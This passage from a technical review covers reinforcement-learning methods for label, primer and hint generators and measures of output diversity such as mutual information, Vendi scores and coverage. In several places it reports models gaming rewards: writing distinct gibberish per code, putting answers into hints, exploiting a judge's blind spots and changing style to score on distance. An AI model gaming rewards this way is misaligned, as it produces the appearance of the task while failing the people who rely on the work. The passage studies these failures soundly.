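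Ding starts with half the problems leaning towards each answer, so the pushes on v cancel. Random sampling soon tips the balance slightly, and the tilt grows for as long as the problems are undecided, meaning that p lies between 0.21 and 0.79. Adding problems slows progress on each one, which gives the tilt more time to grow. The critical number of problems is

$$N_c \approx \frac{\Lambda_c}{\lambda^2 \ln\left[F^\star / F(a)\right]}$$

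where a is the size of the starting log-odds, F* is the push at the edge of the undecided range (about 0.096) and Λ_c is a constant that Ding's simulations put at about 2.6. For λ = 0.1 and problems that start at 62% confidence, the formula gives about 510 problems, and the simulations put the threshold at 536. Above it, the majority-vote reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Batch size mattered little. A batch 16 times as large only roughly doubled the threshold.

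Ding also trained a small Transformer to judge whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. Collapse was more common when the training set was larger and when the starting model was less confident. A version of the network that cancels any push common to all inputs never collapsed, and adding a shared bias to that version brought the collapse back. This is good evidence that the shared direction is a cause of collapse. Predictions made from the network before training were correct in 71% of cases, which is no better than predicting collapse every time. Ding did not test any pretrained language models.

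Labels differ from majority-vote answers in ways that both discourage and encourage vagueness. A grader gives outside information that a model's agreement with itself cannot provide, so training will favour specific labels on prompts where they score better. But a vague label doesn't need a chance early advantage to spread. Wherever the default response is good, the mean reward favours the same kind of phrase, so the effects of different prompts add up from the first update. A shared direction would also help explain Song and colleagues' finding that training made a model's answers less varied on problems where it had never earned a reward.

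Ding tried rewarding balance between the two answers across a whole batch. This prevented collapse and preserved accuracy in the simulations. In the Transformer, the answers stayed balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers began to follow another pattern unrelated to the task. Similarly, penalizing one stock phrase might leave a label generator rotating through several.

### Counting the information in a label

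Mutual information puts vagueness and repetition into one quantity. For a prompt X, a label Z and a response Y, it is

$$I(Z;Y \mid X) = H(Z \mid X) - H(Z \mid X, Y)$$

H is entropy, the uncertainty about Z in bits. If Z takes each value z with probability p(z), its entropy is −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), so eight equally likely values give 3 bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the label before anyone reads the response, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is how much the response reveals about the label.

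Z has to stand for the concept and not the exact words, or the measure would reward rewording just as an entropy bonus does. With that convention, repetition lowers the first term and vagueness raises the second:

| Labels for one prompt | Uncertainty before reading | Uncertainty after reading | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight different ideas, each clear from its response | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
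| Two ideas, each with four wordings | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Eight different ideas that leave no trace in the response | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Congestion charges and bus lanes at 6 to 1 | 0.59 bits | 0 bits | 0.59 bits |

The last row is the optimum from the earlier traffic example under a KL penalty. It includes two ideas, but at those odds they carry little more than half the information of an even split. In practice, a judge can estimate the second term by guessing the label from the response alone, a test known as recoverability.

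Mutual information does not measure quality. The label "Answer in Portuguese" is easy to identify from the response but may be useless. Labels that make the response model write nonsense also score well, as long as each one produces a different kind of nonsense.

### Numbered codes in UpSkill

*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes mutual information directly in the reward. Its labels are numbers with no description. During training, a phrase such as "Strategy 3" appears before a mathematics problem, and the model must learn what strategy 3 should be. The five numbers are equally likely, which fixes the first term at log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The numbers themselves can't repeat a concept, but the model may still learn to produce the same kind of solution for two of them.

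Their added reward for a response y written under code z is

$$r(y; x, z) = \sum_t \log \frac{p(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})}{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{z'} p(y_t \mid x, z', y_{<t})}$$

The numerator is the probability of each token under the code in use, and the denominator is its average probability under all five codes. If code 3 is in use and a token has a probability of 0.5 under it and 0.1 under each of the others, the average is 0.18, and the token earns log(0.5/0.18), about 1.02. A token that is equally likely under every code earns nothing.

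This sum can greatly exceed the mutual information it is meant to estimate. With five equally likely codes, the mutual information for the whole response is at most log 5, or 1.61 in natural logarithms. Once a few words have revealed the code, later words can add no information about it. But the formula still averages over the five codes equally at every token, so each time a response repeats its code's distinctive marks, it can add as much as 1.61 to the sum. In one run, the reward averaged 8.05 near the end of training. Weighting the codes in the denominator by how well they explain the text so far would remove the excess.

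The main test used GSM8K, with 2,000 training problems and 500 test problems. Each cell in the table shows pass@5 (at least one correct response in five), followed by the accuracy of a single response in brackets.

| Model | Before training | Reward for correct answers | Mutual information added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 86.0 (53.4) | 89.8 (58.5) | 93.0 (64.7) |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 90.4 (77.0) | 93.2 (84.2) | 94.0 (78.0) |
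| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 70.4 (31.2) | 75.6 (36.2) | 60.6 (20.4) |

Qwen improved on both measures. Llama solved four more problems out of 500 at pass@5 than it did with ordinary training, but its single-response accuracy was six points lower. The smallest model got worse. The figures for the two trained versions come from the best of several runs, and runs that clearly collapsed were not evaluated. Using 10 or 20 codes instead of five did not improve pass@k.

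Shah and colleagues found that models often collapsed into writing a different kind of gibberish for each code, which still earns the mutual-information reward as defined. These models seldom recovered. One Llama run ended with a high mutual-information reward of 6.35 but an accuracy of 1%. The smallest model often repeated a single word or phrase without end.

Successful codes did not always correspond to different ways of solving a problem either. In one Llama model, code 1 produced chaotic, self-referential text, code 3 restated the problem as a story, code 4 was long-winded, and codes 2 and 5 both gave clean step-by-step solutions. In a Qwen model, the codes differed in habits such as replying in Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax. Shah and colleagues tried to favour differences in meaning by measuring the information from embeddings of whole responses, but training became unstable.

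They also prove that more mutual information guarantees a larger gain in pass@k if two assumptions hold. The first is that the codes average out to the original model. The second is that any difference in a code's outputs comes with a proportional difference in its success rate. A code that only switches the arithmetic into Spanish could break the second assumption.

A KL penalty discouraged gibberish. Shah and colleagues applied it to the average over the five codes, compared with the original model, so the codes could divide up the kinds of text the model already produced but were penalized for text it would rarely write. They tested the penalty in runs with no reward for correct answers. The smallest model scored 62.0% on pass@5 with mutual information alone and 71.2% with the penalty, slightly above its starting point of 70.4%. Llama went from 91.2% to 92.8%, and Qwen from 91.2% to 90.0%.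 These runs also used a learning rate at least 20 times lower, so the penalty may not be the only reason for the stability.

Worded labels have an advantage over numbered codes because a phrase such as "Give buses their own lanes" already means something to the response model. If that model's weights are frozen, it can't learn a private meaning for the phrase, so the label generator has to find words that change the response through their ordinary meaning.

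### Creative priming

Albalak and colleagues train a label generator of this kind. For each prompt, their 8-billion-parameter generator writes eight short primers, and a frozen copy of the same starting model writes eight responses to each. The reward for a primer is a product of six terms, each between 0 and 1:

$$r = C \cdot D_{\text{intra}} \cdot D_{\text{inter}} \cdot J \cdot D^{\text{primer}}_{\text{intra}} \cdot D^{\text{primer}}_{\text{inter}}$$

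| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| C | How far the primer's responses lie from the untrained model's usual responses, multiplied by their quality |
| D_intra | How much the eight responses to this primer differ from each other |
| D_inter | How much they differ from responses to the other primers for the same prompt |
| J | A judge model's opinion of the primer |
| D_intra for primers | How much the primer differs from the other primers for the same prompt |
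| D_inter for primers | How much the primer differs from primers written for other prompts |

All the differences are distances between embeddings. C addresses the credit problem most directly. Before training, the response model writes eight ordinary responses to each prompt as a reference set. The reward for a new response is its average distance from this set, called the deviation, multiplied by a quality score that a logistic curve maps to between 0 and 1. A vague primer earns little reward because it leads to the response model's safe default, which is high in quality but close to the reference set. Nonsense also earns little because its quality score is close to zero, even though it is far from the reference set.

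The second term, D_inter, discourages repeated concepts by favouring primers whose responses no other primer would have produced. The third, D_intra, rewards variety among responses to the same primer, so a primer loose enough to allow eight unrelated essays scores well on it. In this respect D_intra works against mutual information, which is highest when responses to one primer resemble each other and differ from the rest.

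The last term is meant to discourage phrases that suit every prompt. If a generator wrote "look for an unusual angle" each time, the distance between its primers would be zero, and so would the whole product. But vague primers can still differ if they name the topic, because embeddings also depend on the topic. For example, "a creative approach to city traffic" and "a creative approach to falling bakery sales" are some distance apart, although they give the same empty advice. All the comparisons below include this term, so they do not isolate its effect.

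Because the reward multiplies its terms, a primer has to do reasonably well on all of them. A 10% improvement in any term also raises the reward by 10%, whether that term is usually 0.8 or 0.2.

Albalak and colleagues trained on 21,075 open-ended prompts and tested on NoveltyBench, a set of 100 prompts that each have many good answers. They compared priming with two methods that train the response model directly. DGRPO multiplies a response's quality by its average embedding distance from the rest of its group. DARLING multiplies quality by the share of the group that a trained classifier judges to differ in meaning from the response. They also ran both methods with an added deviation reward.

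Each method produced 64 full responses per prompt, and priming used a new primer for each response. A classifier grouped responses with the same meaning into clusters. For the stricter count in the last column, a response had to be at least as good as the untrained model's average for that prompt and at least 0.2 in cosine distance from the nearest of 64 ordinary responses.

| Method | Deviation rewarded | Judged quality | Distinct clusters | Filtered distinct clusters |
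|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model writing primers | – | 91.7 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| DGRPO | No | 87.5 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| DARLING | No | 93.6 | 20.5 | 1.8 |
| Creative priming | No | 88.2 | 39.5 | 16.1 |
| DGRPO | Yes | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | Yes | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative priming | Yes | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

The untrained model without primers scored 90.5 on quality and produced 18.1 clusters. Asking it for primers therefore added very few clusters, and most of the increase came from training. Quality fell by a few points alongside this increase, as the credit problem would lead one to expect when labels move a model off its default.

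Priming's reward drew on 64 responses per prompt, while the other methods used eight. To address this difference, Albalak and colleagues increased DGRPO's group size. DGRPO did best with 32 responses, but it still trailed priming on every combined measure of quality and variety. With 64 responses, its quality fell to 69.1 and its clusters to 24.5. They did not do the same for DARLING, the stronger rival on filtered clusters, though DARLING had trained for five times as many passes over the data.

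They interpret the results as support for a "creative paradox", in which rewarding particular creative outputs makes those outputs more common, whereas rewarding primers teaches a reusable process. A simpler explanation fits much of the same evidence. A frozen response model keeps its ability to write well, whereas one trained directly can score well on a distance measure by changing the form of its responses. When deviation was rewarded, DGRPO's average response shrank from 261 tokens to 23, while DARLING's grew to 410 and filled with headings and lists. Priming reduced the average to 141 tokens and changed the use of common function words least. As with UpSkill's Spanish solutions, a model rewarded for being different can earn the reward through differences of style unless something holds the style fixed.

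The primers also worked with response models that were not used in training. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of distinct clusters rose from 2.8 to 28.5 and judged quality rose from 90.2 to 94.3. Across four commercial models, the number of clusters increased by a factor of 4.5 to 10, and quality held steady or rose. This is strong evidence that the primers act through their ordinary meaning, because a private code would not work with a new model. It also shows that a specific label need not lower quality when the response model is capable enough to use it.

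#### A judge that only finds faults

The term J comes from a judge model that scores each primer on specificity, thinking strategy, content focus, faithfulness to the prompt and focus. Albalak and colleagues also tried a judge that starts from 100 and subtracts 10 points for each of three serious faults, such as piling up unrelated strategies, and 3 for each of four minor ones. Advice so general that it could go before any prompt is a minor fault, so a completely generic primer with no other fault scores 97.

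Without the deviation reward, switching to this judge cut the filtered distinct clusters from 16.1 to 10.4, with non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Average deviation fell from 21.2 to 17.1 out of 100, while quality barely changed (88.2 to 88.9). Albalak and colleagues conclude that a judge that only suppresses faults leads the generator to safe, clean primers. The size of the deduction probably mattered too. The experiment changed both the style of judging and the weight on specificity, so a fault-finding judge that took off 50 points for generic advice might have done better.

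When the reward included deviation, the choice of judge made little difference (22.8 clusters with the original judge and 21.5 with the fault-finder). This is partly because, without deviation, C is just the share of responses above a quality threshold, so a vague primer that leaves the model at its default can earn the full score. Once C also measures distance from the default, the judge no longer has to detect vagueness by reading the primer.

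### Hints that give away the answer

A label can also be too informative. One of Albalak and colleagues' prompts asks what a time traveller notices first on arrival. The primer called for an object that shouldn't exist in the era and gave a hand-carved wooden tablet glowing with blue light as an example. The response described a hand-carved obsidian tablet threaded with pulsing metal, so most of the idea was already in the primer. That is acceptable in a story, where the label generator is meant to choose the idea, but in mathematics it defeats the purpose.

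In RLAD, the hint method of Qu and colleagues, a hint's reward is the solver's average success when given the hint. The easiest way for the generator to earn this reward is to solve the problem and put the answer in the hint. A mutual information reward would not discourage this, since the solver's output would clearly reflect the hint. Qu and colleagues instruct the generator not to reveal the solution and use a judge model to check that it hasn't. For the hints used as starting examples, they also gave a model each hint without the problem, sampled 16 answers, and required all of them to be wrong.

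The hint-only test detects a hint that states the answer. It would miss a hint that gives the whole derivation except the problem's numbers. RLAD's hints moved in that direction, since after training a judge model classed more of them as step-by-step procedures that a reader can follow without further insight. Where the default often fails and answers can be checked against a known correct one, average reward seems to favour step-by-step hints over vague ones.

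Short hints, by contrast, were specific to the problem but added little. For a problem about a train overtaking a runner, one hint advised thinking about the difference between their speeds. That advice would make no sense for most other problems, but a competent solver would start there anyway. In tests on school mathematics, only long, detailed hints from a strong model consistently raised accuracy, and only when the solver was good enough to follow them. A label with this fault would pass a check for whether it fits other prompts, but comparing responses with and without it would show that it adds little.

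The solver can also learn to ignore its hints, which makes any hint uninformative. To prevent this, Qu and colleagues mix in problems without hints and set the reward on those to zero. The KL penalty still applies to these problems and keeps the solver close to its original behaviour on them, so the solver can earn reward only when it has a hint. The effect was modest. On AIME 2025, accuracy averaged over hints was 37.1% without these problems, 36.5% when they had the normal reward and 37.5% when they had zero reward. Combining zero reward with training on easier problems first raised accuracy to 42.5%.

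That final version scored 38.0% without hints and 48.3% with the best of four hints. A judge model found that solutions followed their own hint more often than an unrelated one, and that solutions written under the same hint were more alike than those written under different hints. Spreading a fixed number of attempts over several hints also solved more problems than making them all without hints (71% against 65% in one comparison). Hints also raised the score of o4-mini, a much stronger solver, from 80.4% to 85.8%.

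Qu and colleagues trained the hint generator by collecting hints in batches and fine-tuning it on the successful ones. They did not use GRPO for the generator because running the solver for every new hint took too much compute. The generator also started from examples already shown to raise a solver's success. RLAD therefore shows that a generator with a good start can still write useful hints after reward training, but it doesn't test whether a generator trained with GRPO would drift towards vague ones. When Qu and colleagues tried to have a single network write both the hints and the solutions, it quickly lost the ability to propose hints.

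## Measuring repetition and vagueness

Repetition and vagueness need separate measures because a test for one can miss the other. Measures of repetition are well established, some of them in ecology, although most tests of them used full texts rather than labels. Vagueness has no comparable standard measure, so the three vagueness tests below are proposals that adapt known ideas.

### Counting the ideas in a set

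Suppose a generator writes eight labels for the traffic prompt: five forms of road pricing, two forms of bus priority and one proposal for night deliveries.

The simplest measure is the mean embedding distance, which averages the distance between embeddings over all 28 pairs of labels. It doesn't require anyone to decide which labels share an idea, but the result is hard to interpret and can rank a repetitive set above a more varied one. For example, a set with four wordings each of two unrelated ideas has a mean distance of 0.44 if wordings of the same idea are 0.1 apart and wordings of different ideas are 0.7 apart. A set of eight different but related ideas, all 0.4 apart, has a mean distance of only 0.40.

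The number of concept clusters is easier to interpret. A judge model, a trained classifier or a distance threshold groups the labels that express the same idea, which gives three groups in the example. But a set with six road-pricing labels, one bus-lane label and one night-delivery label also has three groups, even though it is more repetitive.

The effective number of concepts takes the balance into account. With p_i for the share of labels in cluster i, it is the exponential of the entropy:

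$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

In the example, the shares are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The entropy is 0.294 + 0.347 + 0.260 = 0.90, and its exponential is 2.46, so the set is about as varied as one with two and a half equally common ideas. The 6-1-1 set scores 2.09, and a set of eight separate ideas scores 8.

Clustering forces a yes-or-no decision on doubtful cases, such as the earlier auction of permits. The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, avoids this by using a matrix K of the similarities between every pair of labels:

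$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The λ's are the eigenvalues of K/n, where n is the number of labels. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they can replace the cluster shares. If two labels have similarity 1 when they express the same idea and 0 when they don't, the nonzero eigenvalues are 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8, and the score is again 2.46.

Real embeddings are less tidy. The next table assumes a similarity of 0.8 between wordings of one idea and 0.3 between different ideas.

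| Eight labels | Mean distance | Clusters | Effective concepts | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One idea in eight wordings | 0.20 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Clusters of 5, 2 and 1 | 0.50 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Four ideas in two wordings each | 0.63 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Eight ideas | 0.70 | 8 | 8.0 | 6.4 |

The mean distance barely changes when the number of ideas rises from four to eight, and Friedman and Dieng also describe this loss of sensitivity. The Vendi score changes more, but rewording inflates it, so a single idea phrased in different ways scores 2.2. A team that uses the score should first measure this baseline on a set of known paraphrases.

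Vendi scores and cluster-based scores are not interchangeable either. For 73 website designs, *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports a Vendi score of 12.0 and a cluster-based effective number of 6.0, using versions of both measures that give extra weight to common designs. It also warns against estimating a score's uncertainty by resampling with replacement, because the duplicates this creates lower the score.

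Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 embedding-based measures. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how many broader subject areas they came from. A good measure should rank the sets in order of diversity. Graph Entropy, which first links the texts into a network, did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, and the Vendi score reached 0.77. Mean distance did much worse on real sentences than on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Its performance also changed considerably with the embedding model. These results don't show which measure works best on eight short labels, but they are a good reason not to rely on mean distance alone. It also helps to evaluate with a different embedding model from the one in the reward,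 as Albalak and colleagues did.

### Why wording misleads

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) tested common diversity measures against human judgement on full mathematical solutions. Two correct solutions counted as different approaches if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry. Seventeen annotators judged 80 pairs of solutions, with two annotators per pair, and the two agreed on 80% of the pairs.

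Word overlap and embedding distance often disagreed with these judgements, for two reasons. First, correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their approach, because they restate the same conditions and format the answer in the same way. This overlap was 61% on the median problem. Second, when Lee and colleagues slightly changed the wording or notation, solutions with the same approach ended up further apart than unedited solutions with different approaches.

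Given two sets of four solutions, the measures usually ranked a set with two approaches above a set with one. They were much less reliable at comparing sets with two and three approaches, or three and four. A measure based on distinct equations had the same weakness, as did one that used a language model to split solutions into steps.

Labels may be easier to compare than full solutions because they contain less shared text. But rewording is at least as serious a problem for labels as for full solutions, because changing three words of a five-word label changes most of it.

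### Coverage after diversity-aware training

Lee and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 to group correct solutions by approach. The model's judgments matched the human reference on 85% of the pairs, with two errors on the 64 pairs where both annotators had agreed.

A count of clusters rises with the number of solutions, so they estimated how many approaches a fixed number of correct solutions would cover. If M correct solutions fall into clusters of size n_i, the expected number of clusters in a random draw of N is

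$$\text{cov}(N) = \sum_i \left(1 - \binom{M - n_i}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that the draw includes no label from cluster i. For the eight traffic labels, a draw of four is certain to include road pricing, has a 79% chance of including bus priority and a 50% chance of including night deliveries, so the expected coverage is 2.29 clusters. The formula allows comparisons between generators that produce different numbers of usable labels.

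The experiment trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen2.5 for 100 steps on mathematics problems. It compared plain GRPO with methods that also reward variety. DQO rewards differences between embeddings, while DIVER rewards correct solutions for using either different wording or different equations. The table gives the number of approaches among 16 correct solutions, averaged over 150 problems. GPT-5.2 was the judge except in the column for Claude Sonnet 5.

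| Training | 3B | 3B, three seeds | 3B, Claude judge | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.30 | – | 2.13 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.71 ± 0.09 | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.69 ± 0.14 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, wording | 1.52 | 1.61 ± 0.09 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.88 | 1.75 ± 0.12 | 1.71 | 1.57 |

Every trained model covered fewer approaches than its base model, and no diversity method clearly beat GRPO. On the 7B model, all three diversity methods did worse than GRPO, though each was run only once. DIVER raised the measures it rewarded, but between steps 25 and 100, 80.6% of the gain in varied wording came from solutions that used the same approach becoming less similar in wording.

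Every 3B model solved each problem at least 16 times in 64 attempts, so the result may not hold on harder problems. Both models are also small by current standards. But the drop from the base model is several times the variation between seeds, and it appears with either judge.

A separate experiment, which comes close to testing labels, shows that the number of approaches affects accuracy. GPT-5.2 wrote several plans for each problem, and a smaller model wrote solutions that followed them. When the smaller model was Llama 3.2 3B, a majority vote over 16 solutions was right 45.0% of the time if all 16 followed one plan and 57.4% if they were spread over four plans.

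Lee and colleagues gave correct solutions a larger bonus when a 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge placed them in smaller clusters. By GPT-5.2's count, all three versions of this reward produced lower coverage (1.43 to 1.50) than plain GRPO (1.79). In one run, coverage fell by 18% according to the Qwen judge and 38% according to GPT-5.2, so the model had learned to produce differences that only the Qwen judge counted. A team that rewards a diversity measure therefore needs a second, independent measure to evaluate the result.

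### Checking clusters against human annotation

*The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) adds a bonus for "effective entropy", the entropy formula summed only over correct reasoning traces. In effect, the bonus more strongly reinforces correct traces that the model rarely writes. The paper reports that this method produces more variety than GRPO, but it does not compare the method with the starting model.

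Effective entropy is not itself a good measure of variety, because it also depends on accuracy. If Z is the total probability of correct traces and H is the entropy among them, it equals

$$Z H - Z \log Z$$

Suppose a model has four equally likely correct traces. If their total probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6, effective entropy rises from 0.78 to 1.14 even though the model has no new strategy. Fu and colleagues therefore counted strategies separately.

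They sampled 32 traces per problem from each of two trained 7-billion-parameter models and kept the 441 of 500 problems on which both models produced at least eight correct traces. They removed the final answers, embedded the reasoning and merged traces into clusters until the distance between clusters reached a threshold. They set the threshold using labels from human annotators who did not know which method had produced each trace. They fixed this procedure before comparing the methods on repeated random draws of eight correct traces from each.

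Two annotators judged whether each of 600 pairs of traces used the same strategy. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If half the pairs shared a strategy, the annotators agreed on about 91% of all pairs, compared with 80% in Lee and colleagues' study. On separate held-out data, the clustering had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84. If "same strategy" is the positive class, 12% of the pairs it joined were different strategies, and it split 16% of the pairs that belonged together.

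| Eight correct traces per problem | GRPO | With effective entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy clusters | 2.31 | 2.68 |
| Effective number of strategies | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Share of traces in the largest cluster | 68% | 61% |

The gain is modest, at 0.37 clusters per problem (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.50), or about one extra strategy for every three problems. It was 0.31 with a different embedding model and 0.34 when the compared traces had similar lengths, so neither the choice of embedding nor longer reasoning explains much of it. Because the clustering makes errors, the difference between the methods is more trustworthy than the absolute counts.

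The annotation protocol would also work for labels and would take little effort, since reading two labels takes seconds. The threshold would have to be set again, because distances between short phrases differ from distances between long reasoning traces.

### Does training narrow the meaning or only the phrasing?

A model that settles on one style of writing looks less varied even if it keeps all its ideas. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) separated changes in style from changes in ideas in mathematical reasoning. They collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 competition problems, split them into steps and merged steps with the same meaning, which gave each problem a tree of possible solution paths. A language model judged which steps matched. Its agreement with other judges had a kappa of 0.90, and two people who checked 100 decisions found five errors.

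One study compared three continuations from a branching point. Two had the same meaning but different wording, and the third had a different meaning. The study calculated how evenly a model divided its probability between the first two, and then between one of those and the third. An even split has high entropy and means the model has little preference between the two.

In all four model families, models trained with reinforcement learning had stronger preferences between meanings than models trained only to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Preferences between wordings also became stronger in three families. The change for meanings was larger than the change for wordings in every family except Qwen3-8B, where the two were too close to tell apart. The narrowing therefore affects meaning as well as style.

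These comparisons used fixed continuations, which a model might rarely write on its own. So Saha and colleagues also had models from two of the families write 128 continuations from each of 200 starting points, and compared each imitation-trained model before and after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B lost an average of 2.3 distinct branches and Gemma 3 12B lost 8.0. Entropy fell by 0.17 and 0.43, which, in natural logarithms, reduces the effective number of branches by about 16% and 35%. All of these results concern steps within a solution, and a label generator might narrow more or less.

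### Counting only acceptable outputs

Random text is highly varied, so a diversity score can rise because the outputs got worse. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts variety only among outputs that meet a quality standard. Its programming test sampled 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error, and two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs.

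Including validity in the count reversed the comparison between base models and models trained on human preferences. The preference-trained models were less diverse by embedding distance, with an effect size of −2.29 (the difference in standard deviations), but more diverse by the count that included validity, with an effect size of +1.29. The effect size for creative writing also reversed, from −4.58 to +1.53, although a language model judged both quality and similarity in that case.

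The preference-trained models produced more distinct ideas than models trained by imitation because many more of their programs were valid. Among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models produced more duplicates.

The conclusion depends on what is counted. Suppose a base generator writes eight different labels, three of which are acceptable. After training, it writes eight acceptable labels, but they express only four ideas, each worded in two ways.

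| Count | Base generator | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas, any quality | 8 | 4 |
| Distinct acceptable ideas in eight labels | 3 | 4 |
| Expected ideas among three acceptable labels | 3 | 2.6 |

The middle row is the relevant one for someone who will use the eight labels. The bottom row shows whether training has narrowed the generator's range of good ideas, and it corresponds to the counts in Lee et al. and Fu et al. A team should report both rows, along with the share of labels that pass the quality threshold.

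One of Shypula and colleagues' formulas can overstate diversity when some outputs are invalid. It averages distance over all pairs and gives any pair with one valid and one invalid output the maximum distance of 1. Four copies of one good label and four invalid labels would therefore score 16/28, or 0.57. Dividing the number of distinct valid outputs by the total gives 1/8, which describes that set better.

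Saha and colleagues' maze experiment separates validity from variety, because software can block illegal moves. Without blocking, a model trained by imitation solved 7.6% of 500 mazes, and the same model after reinforcement learning solved 13.0%. With illegal moves blocked, the imitation-trained model solved 62.6%, and the model after reinforcement learning solved 39.2%. Reinforcement learning had mainly taught the model to avoid walls, so once neither model could hit one, the more varied model did better. By analogy, a team with a reliable filter for bad labels may get better results from an earlier, less accurate checkpoint than from the final one.

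### Three tests for vagueness

The easiest sign of vagueness to measure is the reuse of labels across unrelated prompts. A team could collect 200 prompts on unrelated subjects, have the generator write eight labels for each, and blank out any words taken from the prompt, so that adding the topic to a stock phrase doesn't make it look new. The reuse rate is the share of labels that match the meaning of at least one label written for a different prompt. If 480 of the 1,600 labels do, the rate is 30%. Each added prompt creates more chances of a match, so a fair comparison of two generators must use the same prompts.

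A share is easier to interpret than the average distance in Albalak and colleagues' reward, which can hide a handful of stock phrases. The prompts must be unrelated, because some reuse is desirable. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, want a strategy to keep its meaning across related problems, as proof by induction does. "Use induction" is a reasonable label for two problems in number theory, but not for one problem about traffic and another about bakery sales.

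A label can be vague even if the generator has used it only once. To detect this, the team could give a judge model the label, again with the prompt's words blanked out, and ask whether it would be sensible advice for each of five prompts on other subjects. "Bring in the stakeholders" might get five yeses and "give buses their own lanes" none. This adapts the specificity score in creative priming, but asking about particular prompts depends less on how the judge interprets "specific". The team should check the judge's answers against labels that people have already sorted. Like any check against other prompts, the test would miss the earlier hint about the train and the runner, which was specific but added little.

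Recoverability measures whether the label affects the response, so it can catch such cases:

1. Keep one label from each concept cluster.
2. Have the response model write several responses under each label.
3. Delete phrases in the responses that repeat the label's wording.
4. Show a judge the prompt, one response and the list of labels in random order, and ask which label produced the response.
5. Compare the judge's accuracy with chance.

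With k labels and an accuracy of a, a convenient score is

$$R = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 when the judge is always right. If there are eight labels and the judge is right 62.5% of the time, R is 0.57. Accuracy reliably above chance also shows that the mutual information between label and response is greater than zero. The test needs enough responses, however. With 200 responses and eight labels, chance accuracy is 12.5% with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so a result of 15% would mean little.

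Repeated labels can be mistaken for vague ones. If all eight labels are wordings of a congestion charge, a judge can't tell which one produced a response, even though every label changed it. Accepting any label from the right cluster of similar labels creates a different problem. If the clusters contain 5, 2 and 1 labels, a judge that always picks the largest, road pricing, is right 62.5% of the time without reading the responses. Keeping one label per cluster, with an equal number of responses for each, avoids both problems and sets chance accuracy at one in three.

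Recoverability may also be low because the response model ignores the labels. Altabaa and Lafferty explain how this happens when a model learns to use hidden strategy codes. The pretrained model can already write its usual responses without a code, so if it is trained only to reproduce them, it can fully meet that objective while ignoring the code. A response model can also ignore a worded label, just as it can ignore RLAD's hints. If labels pass the reuse and judge tests but recoverability stays near chance, it is useful to repeat the recoverability test with specific labels written by people. If the judge can't recover those either, making the generator's labels more specific is unlikely to help.

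## Choosing how the labels are drawn

A team can often get more varied labels from a model by changing how the labels are drawn, while leaving the reward unchanged. The table compares five ways to get eight labels for one prompt.

| Method | Calls to the label generator | Main weakness | What receives credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 8, all at once | Repeated concepts | Each label, for its own responses |
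| List in one response | 1 | Shorter, weaker ideas | The whole list, unless the team scores its labels separately |
| One after another, earlier labels in view | 8, in sequence | Later labels follow earlier themes | Each label, though each has a different context |
| Menu fixed in advance | 0 | Labels too general for the prompt | Only the response model |
| Numbered codes | 0 | Codes that act alike or differ only in style | The response model, which gives each code its meaning |

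### Independent samples

Drawing labels separately suits GRPO, because every label answers the same prompt and has its own responses. But each label is drawn without reference to the others, so each is likely to express the idea the model produces most often. Xue and colleagues report that strategies in the same StraTA group were highly similar even at a raised temperature.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) shows how badly a model can fail to draw at random when each draw is a separate request. Asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. When the prompt asked for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A every time. The model did well, however, when a single request asked for a list of example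 draws or for the probabilities. Over five such tasks, the average distance from the target distribution was 0.52 for separate requests and 0.03 for either kind of single request, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

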